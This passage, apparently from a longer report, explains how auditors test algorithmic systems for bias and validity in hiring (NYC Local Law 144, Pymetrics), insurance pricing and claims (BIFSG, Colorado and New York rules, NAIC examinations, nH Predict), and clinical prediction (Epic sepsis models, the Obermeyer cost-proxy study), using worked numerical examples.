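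Employers shared only 42 models. More often, they used different models to score the same game results. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and Pymetrics reused the results for later applications, so one poor performance could affect a person's applications to every client for most of a year.

Another possible explanation is that some of these people may have kept applying for jobs that didn't suit them. The researchers had no independent measure of how well anyone would have done the work. To explore this, they asked Pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the researchers limited the simulation to models that each person might plausibly have encountered, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions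 had been independent.

The 4% figure is based on only the 522 applicants who applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four applications is more reliable because it is based on more than 35,000 people.

An auditor of a widely used tool therefore needs to test for adverse impact separately for each job. The auditor also needs to link each applicant's results across employers, which is the only way to detect repeated rejection. The vendor usually holds the records for this second test, but Local Law 144 does not require the test.

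### Whether a score means anything

A tool that chose applicants at random would be useless, but its impact ratios would be close to 1 in any large sample. Under the city's law, an auditor may use test data when there are too few historical records, and the city sets no standard for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that came close to testing a random tool, because a random-number function generated the applicants' scores.

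Local Law 144 requires no evidence of validity, which is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure and supports the decision based on it. For a personality score, an auditor has to examine whether the game or questionnaire measures the trait and whether the trait is related to performance in the job. If a game is supposed to measure willingness to take risks, for example, its results should agree with other good measures of risk-taking and should not mainly reflect practice at video games.

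The clearest test of the second link is to score applicants, hide the scores from the people hiring, and compare the scores with later performance. Suppose an employer hires 100 high scorers and 100 low scorers this way. After a year, managers who haven't seen the scores rate 62 of the high scorers and 58 of the low scorers as good at the job. The z-test gives about 0.6, so the employer has no real evidence that the score helps identify good workers.

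Few employers want to hire people their software rates poorly, but comparing scores with job performance among high scorers alone can make a useful score look weak. A cheaper method is to test current employees and compare their scores with their existing performance ratings. However, these employees may differ from applicants in experience and motivation.

Pymetrics trains its models to distinguish a client's employees from random people in a database. A model could do this well by detecting something the employees share, such as a similar education, without predicting which applicants would do good work. Accuracy in training therefore doesn't establish a model's validity, which neither study of Pymetrics tested. Wilson and colleagues excluded validity because they considered it beyond their expertise as computer scientists, and Bommasani and colleagues lacked the data.

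#### Stability

A score should also stay much the same when nothing relevant has changed. To test this, an auditor can have the same people take an assessment twice, a few weeks apart, or submit the same CV once as a PDF and once as plain text. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2022 framework by Rhea and colleagues for external audits of the stability of personality predictions in hiring.

The device a candidate uses can also affect their results. Wilson and colleagues report that people play some of Pymetrics' games differently in a web browser than in a mobile app, so the company adjusts its data. An auditor could check the adjustment by randomly assigning people to a phone or a computer and comparing their results.

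The most useful measure of a tool's stability is how many decisions change when people retake the assessment. If 1,000 people take it twice and 120 move between "recommend" and "do not recommend", the tool's recommendations are inconsistent for 12% of them, even if the average score hardly changes. Instability does more damage when a vendor reuses one stored result for other employers. But a score can be stable and still worthless, as it would be if software ranked accountants by height.

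#### Age and disability

Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes the omission of age and disability from the city's audit partly to industry lobbying while the city was drafting its rules. The same calculation would work for age, for instance by comparing applicants aged 40 and over, whom US federal law protects, with younger ones. The main difficulty is that employers may not have recorded applicants' ages.

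A single ratio works less well for disability, because a timed game could shut out someone with a hand tremor and have no effect on someone who is deaf, and an average of the two would hide the problem. An auditor would learn more by asking people with different disabilities to use the tool and checking that accommodations work, such as the settings for colour-blindness and dyslexia in Pymetrics' games. Under the city's rule, employers must tell candidates how to request an accommodation or an alternative process, but the department says the rule does not require them to provide an alternative.

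An auditor may go beyond the city's minimum, but a client who only wants to comply has little reason to pay for more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### How many employers comply

Few employers have published an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with audit reports and 13 with the required notice to applicants. The others did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance".

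Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year to find 116 audits, which came from 44 reports and covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city had no public collection of audits, and some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for, so readers couldn't test for the problem that Bommasani and colleagues later found.

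At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This doesn't show that half of the tools have adverse impact, because a full audit in the city's format contains more than 20 ratios, some for very small groups, and the city doesn't require a significance test. Many of the calculations were also questionable. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. This happened mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

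The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system ineffective. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same material. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the department.

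The 17 are possible violations, not companies. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they concern the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The department had picked the 32 companies from lists of employers known to have posted an audit, so the comparison does not cover employers that posted none.

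In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including closer review of published audits and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported, or to study why so few people complain.

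The method of calculation has not changed. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still refers employers to the 2023 rule, including its pooled example. A newer law, the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires research into how algorithmic tools affect employees.

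## Insurance: testing underwriting, pricing and claims

Insurers sort people by how much they are likely to cost, so an auditor can't start by expecting similar shares of each group to get through, the way an auditor of a hiring tool can. A 70-year-old pays more than a 30-year-old for the same life insurance, and few people call that unfair. The auditor has to work out which differences between groups go beyond differences in expected cost, usually without knowing customers' race. In the United States, state examiners do more of this work than private auditors.

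### When a difference in price is unfair

US states generally forbid insurance rates that are "unfairly discriminatory". Insurers and regulators have traditionally taken this to mean charging different prices to people with the same expected costs. An insurer can therefore defend a pricing factor with an actuarial justification, which is evidence that the factor predicts claims or expenses. US actuarial standards do not require proof that the factor causes those costs. In most states, a car insurer may use credit history if drivers with poor credit make costlier claims, even when it does not know why.

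A factor can pass that test and still stand in for race. In 2020, the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz defined proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral factor that helps an insurer at least partly because of its link with a protected trait. This can happen unintentionally. If race helps predict the outcome, a model trained without it can pick up the same information from other data.

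Suppose a car insurer buys a score derived from people's shopping habits and compares it with the yearly claims of 200 drivers.

| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | $600 each (80 drivers) | $600 each (20 drivers) |
| Group B | $400 each (20 drivers) | $400 each (80 drivers) |
| Average for both groups | $560 | $440 |

Within each group, the score predicts nothing. It is useful only because it separates group A from group B, which is why the bottom row seems to justify charging low scorers $120 more.

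Real factors usually predict claims partly on their own and partly by standing in for group membership. If low scorers also cost $50 more than high scorers in the same group, the overall difference would be $170, of which $120 would still come from group membership. An auditor can separate the two parts by adding group membership to the statistical model of claims and seeing how much of the score's effect remains.

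### Three views of proxy discrimination

Insurers generally argue that a factor is fair if it predicts cost. If one insurer drops the factor, its low-cost customers subsidise the others and may leave for a competitor that still uses it. In 2021 the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers, adopted a definition of proxy discrimination that suits this view. It covers only the intentional use of a neutral factor to discriminate.

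Consumer advocates such as the Center for Economic Justice reply that insurers' data reflect past discrimination. If police stop Black drivers more often, a record of traffic violations partly measures policing. The advocates want insurers to test outcomes by race and remove any part of a factor's effect that comes from its link with race.

Most regulators fall between the two. Connecticut's insurance department expects insurers to take "proactive steps to avoid proxy discrimination", according to DoingItLocal's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Insurance*. Colorado's statute forbids a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group if it "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice". The statute therefore allows some disparity if losses and costs account for it, but it sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable".

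The definition that depends on intent is the hardest to audit, because a model has no motives to examine and few companies will have documented a plan to use shopping habits as a proxy for race. Outcomes are easier to test, as long as the auditor knows which group each customer belongs to.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

A common way to estimate customers' race is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It starts with the racial mix of people who share the customer's surname, then adjusts for first name and neighbourhood:

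P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(q | s) × P(f | q) × P(g | q)]

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to racial group r. P(f | r) is the share of that group with first name f, and P(g | r) is the share of the group that lives in area g. The sum runs over every group q, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

With invented numbers for one applicant, the calculation looks like this.

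| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Share of the group with this first name | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Share of the group living in this area | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Product of the three, in ten-millionths | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability (product ÷ 3.5) | 17% | 80% | 3% |

The surname alone suggests a White applicant, but adding the first name and address reverses that. The formula assumes that surname, first name and address are unrelated within a racial group. This is often untrue, for instance if Black families in mostly White suburbs choose different first names from Black families elsewhere. The method is also worse at telling Black from White Americans than at identifying Hispanic or Asian Americans, because many Black and White families share surnames.

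#### How errors change the measured gap

Suppose a life insurer approves 70% of 1,000 Black applicants and 90% of 1,000 White applicants. The auditor assigns everyone to their more likely group and mislabels 200 people from each. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the people labelled Black include 560 approved Black applicants and 180 approved White ones, an approval rate of 74%. The rate for people labelled White is 86%, so the audit measures a gap of 12 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

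Labelling errors can also exaggerate a gap. The mislabelled Black applicants may live in richer, mostly White areas, where the insurer approves 90% of them, and the mislabelled White applicants in poorer, mostly Black areas, where it approves 70% of them. If the true overall approval rates are still 70% for Black applicants and 90% for White applicants, the insurer approves 66% of the people labelled Black and 94% of those labelled White, so the measured gap grows from 20 points to 28.

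An auditor can avoid firm labels by counting the applicant in the table as 0.80 of a Black applicant and 0.17 of a White one. This can also hide a gap. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White, based on their names and addresses. If the insurer approves 30 of the 50 Black applicants and 40 of the 50 White ones, the weighted method gives both groups a 70% approval rate.

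The best check is to ask a random sample of customers for their race, through an organisation that keeps the answers from the insurer's pricing staff, and compare the answers with the estimates. People who decline to answer may differ from those who respond, but even a modest sample would indicate which way the errors bias the result.

### Colorado's law and its unfinished test

Colorado proposed requiring life insurers to infer race, which New York City forbids auditors of hiring tools to do. Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, targets unfair discrimination through external consumer data and the algorithms and models that use it. According to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *SB21-169 and Life Insurance* (2023), the law covers life, car, home and health insurers, and protects characteristics including race, religion, sex, disability and gender identity. Insurers subject to SB 21-169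 are largely exempt from SB 26-189, the state's newer law on automated decisions.

On 27 September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft regulation for testing life insurance underwriting, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The draft, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, has separate sections on estimating race, approving applications, setting premiums and testing individual variables. Holistic AI, which sells AI audits, notes that insurers would have had to repeat the tests every year.

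The first step was to infer each applicant's race with BIFSG. The insurer would then fit a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to its approvals:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b₁(Black) + b₂(Hispanic) + b₃(Asian or Pacific Islander) + controls

Here p is the probability of approval, and White applicants are the comparison group. The permitted controls were policy type, face amount (the sum the policy pays out), age, sex and tobacco use. A linear regression with the same controls would compare premiums per $1,000 of face amount.

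A gap would lead to further testing only if it was statistically significant and reached 5 percentage points for approvals, or 5% for premiums. If the model estimated approval rates of 90% for White applicants and 84% for otherwise similar Black applicants, the insurer would have to look for the external variables behind the difference. If Black customers paid $2.08 per $1,000 and White customers paid $2.00, the gap would be 4% and the insurer would not have to test further.

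Errors in inferred race make that limit less strict than it looks. With the random mislabelling in the earlier example, the test would measure only 60% of the true gap. A true gap of 8 points would show up as 4.8 points, and the insurer could stop.

The choice of controls matters just as much. The first stage did not control for medical history, so a gap could reflect differences in health rather than anything in the external data, and an insurer would see that as a false alarm. But a test that controlled for every factor the insurer uses could hide the proxies it was meant to detect. Colorado's two stages are a sensible compromise, because the first tests for a gap with few controls and the second tests for its source.

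The American Academy of Actuaries (2023, 2024) supported the state's initiative in its comments on the draft and again in its comments on a rival version from the American Council of Life Insurers, the industry's trade group.

Colorado has not adopted either version, but it has a governance rule, Regulation 10-1-1, which first applied to life insurers in November 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Notice of Adoption* extends the rule to private car insurance and health benefit plans. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, the extension took effect on 15 October 2025, and insurers must comply fully by 1 July 2026. The rule requires board oversight and a risk management system, and it expressly covers telematics, the driving data that some car insurers collect.

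The regulation also requires insurers to describe, in their annual reports, the statistical tests they use to detect unfair discrimination. Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* addressed questions from life insurers about how to do this before the state had specified which tests to run. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the state now waives the description for life, car and health insurers until it adopts testing rules. An examiner in Colorado can therefore ask who approved a model and how the insurer supervises it, but has no official threshold for an unacceptable racial gap.

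### New York's circular letter

In Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued on 11 July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services instead explains how it interprets existing anti-discrimination law when insurers use external data or AI in underwriting and pricing. The letter does not cover claims.

An insurer should first check whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even with that explanation, it must search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs. The insurer can limit the analysis to groups whose membership it knows or can reasonably infer with accepted statistical methods.

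The letter suggests several statistics, including the impact ratio used in hiring, the odds of denial and z-tests, but sets no pass mark for any of them. An insurer can therefore choose a measure that suits its product, but unless it commits to one beforehand, it can also calculate several and emphasise the most flattering. Colorado's draft would have made insurers easier to compare. New York asks whether the insurer could price risk about as well with less harm to one group, which Colorado's thresholds do not address.

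Neither state's current rules set a maximum gap for insurance models. In November 2026, California's insurance department was still asking insurers how they use AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The EU's AI Act will treat models that price life and health insurance as high-risk, but lets developers assess their own models.

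### The questionnaire for state examiners

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate, has been writing AI questions for state examinations of insurers' finances and treatment of customers. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the NAIC changed the document's name from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion, since the document is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

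The draft, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, has four questionnaires, called exhibits.

| Exhibit | What it asks the insurer for |
|---|---|
| A: use of AI | Numbers of AI systems and models in each part of the business, from marketing to claims, plus a list of models with their risk levels |
| B: governance | Who runs the AI programme, how the insurer tests its own and vendors' systems, how it handles complaints, and whether it cut staff when it introduced a system |
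| C: high-risk models | Each model's version, purpose, vendor, limitations, tests and last test date, and any action by regulators over its use |
| D: data | Which of 24 kinds of data the models use, including race, income, social media and voice analysis, and who supplied them |

An examiner may start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only for low-risk work. Otherwise, the examiner narrows the questions to particular systems. Suppose a health insurer lists 40 systems, and the examiner wants to review prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before treatment. The insurer uses nine models for this and rates three of them high-risk, so the examiner requests Exhibit C for those three and Exhibit D for the data they use.

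The insurer decides which models are high-risk, and this is the weak point. The draft also defines inherent risk as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting, although Exhibit C separately covers harm to consumers. A model that wrongly refuses many small claims poses little financial danger to the insurer and may save it money. The examiner could guard against this by requesting Exhibit C for one or two of the other six models, chosen at random.

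The supplement includes questions about how insurers test for unfair discrimination, but does not prescribe a test. An insurer could answer every question thoroughly and still have a large racial gap in its prices. The answers are most useful for deciding where to look. The examiner then needs records of individual decisions.

#### The 2026 pilot

Twelve states have tested the supplement: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), the states had been meeting almost weekly since March. Some used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. States could change or add questions, which makes the results harder to compare. The pilot was due to run through September,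 and a final version was to be considered for adoption at the association's fall meeting.

The pilot's scope grew in September, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. Version 5.0 of the supplement, released for comment that month, added guidance on machine learning that gives generalised linear models as an example. Actuaries have used these models for decades to combine factors such as age and mileage into a price. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* explains that Exhibit A now counts generalised linear models separately from generative AI and other machine learning, so that an examiner can narrow the inquiry if an insurer uses only one type.

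Including the older models is right, because the shopping score in the earlier example would do the same harm in a simple formula as in a neural network. It also adds paperwork for insurers when the system classed as AI is a pricing method that regulators have reviewed for years.

#### What the industry objects to

Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups had heavily criticised the project before it began, and that ten insurers were due to take part. One comment letter to NAIC on version 2.0 asked regulators to drop Exhibit D, calling it too burdensome and some of its data categories unclear. BCBSA, the association of Blue Cross Blue Shield health insurers, objected that the draft didn't make clear when a regulator should ask for more information, and wanted instructions that would make states act alike.

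The second objection is stronger. Two states could have received the same answers and reached different conclusions, and an insurer could not have known what either state was looking for. Version 5.0 partly addresses this with an example of when to stop after Exhibit A, and it leaves the choice of companies to the association's existing handbooks. The request to drop Exhibit D is harder to justify, because without a list of inputs an examiner can't tell which variables might be proxies for race. Version 5.0 keeps the exhibit but lets regulators remove data types that don't apply to a line of business.

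#### Why examiners do most of this work

State examiners can legally demand an insurer's records, including customer files that a private auditor would see only with the insurer's permission. They can also question several insurers that buy the same vendor's model. Insurers still hire private firms to test models or prepare for an examination, and states sometimes hire outside specialists as examiners.

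The public sees less of the results than under New York City's hiring law. Under the supplement, insurers' answers are to be kept confidential to the extent state law allows, so customers may never learn what an examiner found. Confidentiality probably makes insurers more candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the examiner asked the right questions.

### Connecticut's proposal for continuing tests

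Examinations may be years apart, but a vendor can update a model at any time. Connecticut now proposes that insurers keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims. Rodriguez (2026) reported the plan on 4 December in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, adding that insurers would need ways to halt unauthorised actions by AI. This requirement suits systems that can act on their own, such as by issuing a payment, because an error can spread before anyone reviews it.

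The proposal would go further than the state's existing guidance. In *Bulletin MC 25*, the Connecticut Insurance Department relies partly on the state's unfair insurance practices law and expects insurers to adopt governance frameworks. Ongoing tests would help an auditor most if the insurer kept dated results for each version of a model, including tests the model failed.

Connecticut introduced separate AI rules in September for the health plans that cover state employees, according to *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026). The state is a customer of these plans as well as a regulator, and *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans* (Udoma, 2026) puts their membership at more than 270,000.

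### Claims: the nH Predict lawsuit

Claims, unlike pricing, raise the question of whether the insurer followed a policy the customer has already paid for. A refusal can be wrong even if the insurer treats every racial group alike.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient leaving hospital with earlier patients to predict how long the patient will need care, for example in a nursing home. UnitedHealth offers Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. In November 2023, the estates of two people who had belonged to these plans sued the company in federal court in Minnesota.

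The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used predictions from the nH Predict tool to cut off care that patients' own doctors considered necessary. It also alleges that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted length, later tightened the target to 1%, and disciplined people who missed it. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The company says the tool is a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's insurance plan.

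#### What is known so far

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. It let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The court did not decide whether the tool had caused any wrongful denial.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise is consistent with the complaint, but changes in patients, staff or policy could also have contributed.

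The complaint's most quoted figure, an error rate above 90%, is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of members appeal. If 10,000 patients received denials, 20 appealed and 18 won, the reversal rate would be 90%. Reviewers would have confirmed 18 wrongful denials, or 0.18% of the total, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. But very sick patients may be unable to appeal, so the low number of appeals doesn't show that the remaining denials were sound.

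#### Which records would settle it

An auditor could estimate the real error rate by drawing a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. Independent clinicians would review the medical records without seeing the prediction or the insurer's decision. If they judged 120 of 400 denials wrong, the estimated error rate would be 30%, plus or minus about 4.5 percentage points.

That would show how often the insurer was wrong, but not whether the tool was responsible. For that, the auditor needs each prediction with its date and software version, the treating doctor's recommendation, the date coverage ended and the reviewer's notes. Many stays ending on the predicted day would suggest that the tool influenced decisions, but an accurate tool would produce the same pattern. A better test is whether stays moved closer to the predictions when the alleged target fell from 3% to 1%.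 If they did while patients' conditions and doctors' recommendations stayed the same, the target probably changed the decisions.

The auditor also needs the instructions to staff, their performance reviews and the computer logs that record which files a reviewer opened before refusing care. An insurer's assurance that a person makes the final decision is weak evidence. Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best told the NAIC working group in August 2026 that insurers' most consistent answer to him about governance is a "human in the loop", and that they mostly give it in conversation. He said a company should be able to produce an example of a person challenging or changing a result.

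Several rules now depend on such records. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, and the federal Medicare agency has said that an algorithm may assist with that assessment but may not replace it. Since 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Colorado's health insurers must have a human in the loop for coverage decisions, including prior authorisations, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). A signature on each denial would not show compliance with the Medicare rule if the logs showed that the reviewer never opened the patient's file.

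## Healthcare: testing clinical tools where they are used

A clinical tool can do well in its developer's tests but badly in the hospital that buys it. The hospital's patients may be sicker than those in the tests, its laboratory slower or its scanners newer, and its nurses may have learned to ignore alerts. An auditor therefore needs results from the place where staff use the tool and has to decide which measure of success matters there.

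### Why rare conditions produce more false alarms

Suppose the hospital group with the sepsis alert uses it at two hospitals. At its specialist centre, 7% of patients develop sepsis, and at its community hospital, 2% do. The auditor starts with two measures:

sensitivity = patients with sepsis who get an alert ÷ all patients with sepsis

specificity = patients without sepsis who get no alert ÷ all patients without sepsis

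A nurse who receives an alert wants to know something else, which is how likely the patient is to have sepsis. This is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = patients with sepsis who get an alert ÷ all patients who get an alert

Suppose the alert has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% at both hospitals, and each treats 10,000 patients.

| | Specialist centre | Community hospital |
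|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 420 | 120 |
| False alarms | 930 | 980 |
| False alarms per correct alert | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| PPV | 31% | 11% |

Staff at the community hospital get nearly four times as many false alarms for each correct alert, although the tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same. They may reasonably start to ignore it.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, the score at which the tool raises an alert. Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which covers every threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

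Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a tool estimates a 20% risk of sepsis for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should develop it. Drift is a change over time in a tool's performance or in the data it receives, for example after a hospital replaces its scanners.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic, the health records company, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

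According to Patient Safety Solutions, a publisher of material on medical errors, the model raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so about seven in eight alerts were false.

The researchers and Epic defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when sepsis began. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, Epic based its definition on treatment for sepsis, whereas the researchers used diagnostic criteria from two federal health agencies.

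The timing mattered more because the model's inputs included antibiotics. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the patient's score can rise in response. The alert that follows may be correct, but it comes after the doctor already suspected sepsis.

An audit could have exposed these problems by defining sepsis from clinical signs and counting only the alerts that came before treatment. It would also have needed to use the hospital's own patients. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so a good result at one hospital did not reliably predict a good result at another.

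### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems. The new model outperformed the old one at all four, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

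To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

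MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis rate but a higher PPV than Michigan, because its much higher specificity outweighed the rarity of sepsis. An auditor therefore can't predict the number of false alarms from the sepsis rate alone.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during their stay. The Michigan and Oregon hospitals were all specialist centres, where patients stayed longer and had more complicated illnesses. Emory and MetroHealth also treated many patients whose sepsis began in the emergency department.

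A hospital shouldn't copy another's settings. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

#### What the headline figures leave out

The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour unless a blood count is available. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Flagging 60% of the remaining cases therefore means flagging only about 42% of the total, which is the figure a hospital needs to know how many septic patients the model would flag in time.

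The model's measured reliability also depends on what counts as one prediction. The PPVs in the table are calculated per stay, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours of a high score, they found that staff would have had to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total number but did not make the remaining alerts much more reliable.

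Alerts can also change the records that researchers use to judge them. The study counted patients as septic only if clinicians had ordered both antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection). An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can turn a false alarm into a recorded case, while a septic patient whom nobody treats isn't counted. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests that alerts created few false cases. An auditor could check for both errors by having clinicians review a random sample of charts without seeing the model's scores.

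### Spending as a stand-in for medical need

A poorly chosen outcome can also hide racial bias. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year.

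The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a sicker Black patient could have the same predicted cost as a healthier White one. Obermeyer and colleagues point to possible causes of this gap, such as poor transport, less trust in the health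 system and discrimination.

In a simulation that removed this gap in health, the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

#### The criterion that would have caught it

An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs for each race would have passed the algorithm. To find the fault, the auditor needed to check whether patients with the same score were about equally ill, whatever their race. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now prompts auditors to ask whether what a model predicts is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

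Testing this requires medical records as well as insurance claims, though even those miss undiagnosed illness.

The algorithm's maker had a reasonable argument for predicting cost, since the programme partly aimed to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this but add that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises. They trained three new models on the same patients to see how much the choice of outcome to predict mattered.

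| What the model predicted | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs that group accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients but captured somewhat less of the spending. A health system has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, and an auditor should ask who decided.

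Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. They could enrol patients with lower scores, but 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

After the study, the algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. In an experiment with the researchers, it replaced cost with a combination of cost and health. Among patients with the same scores, this reduced Black patients' excess chronic conditions by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. Later work suggests that auditors may not need such large datasets to spot a distorted outcome. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared the same three outcomes using 1,024 patients.

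### The medical algorithmic audit

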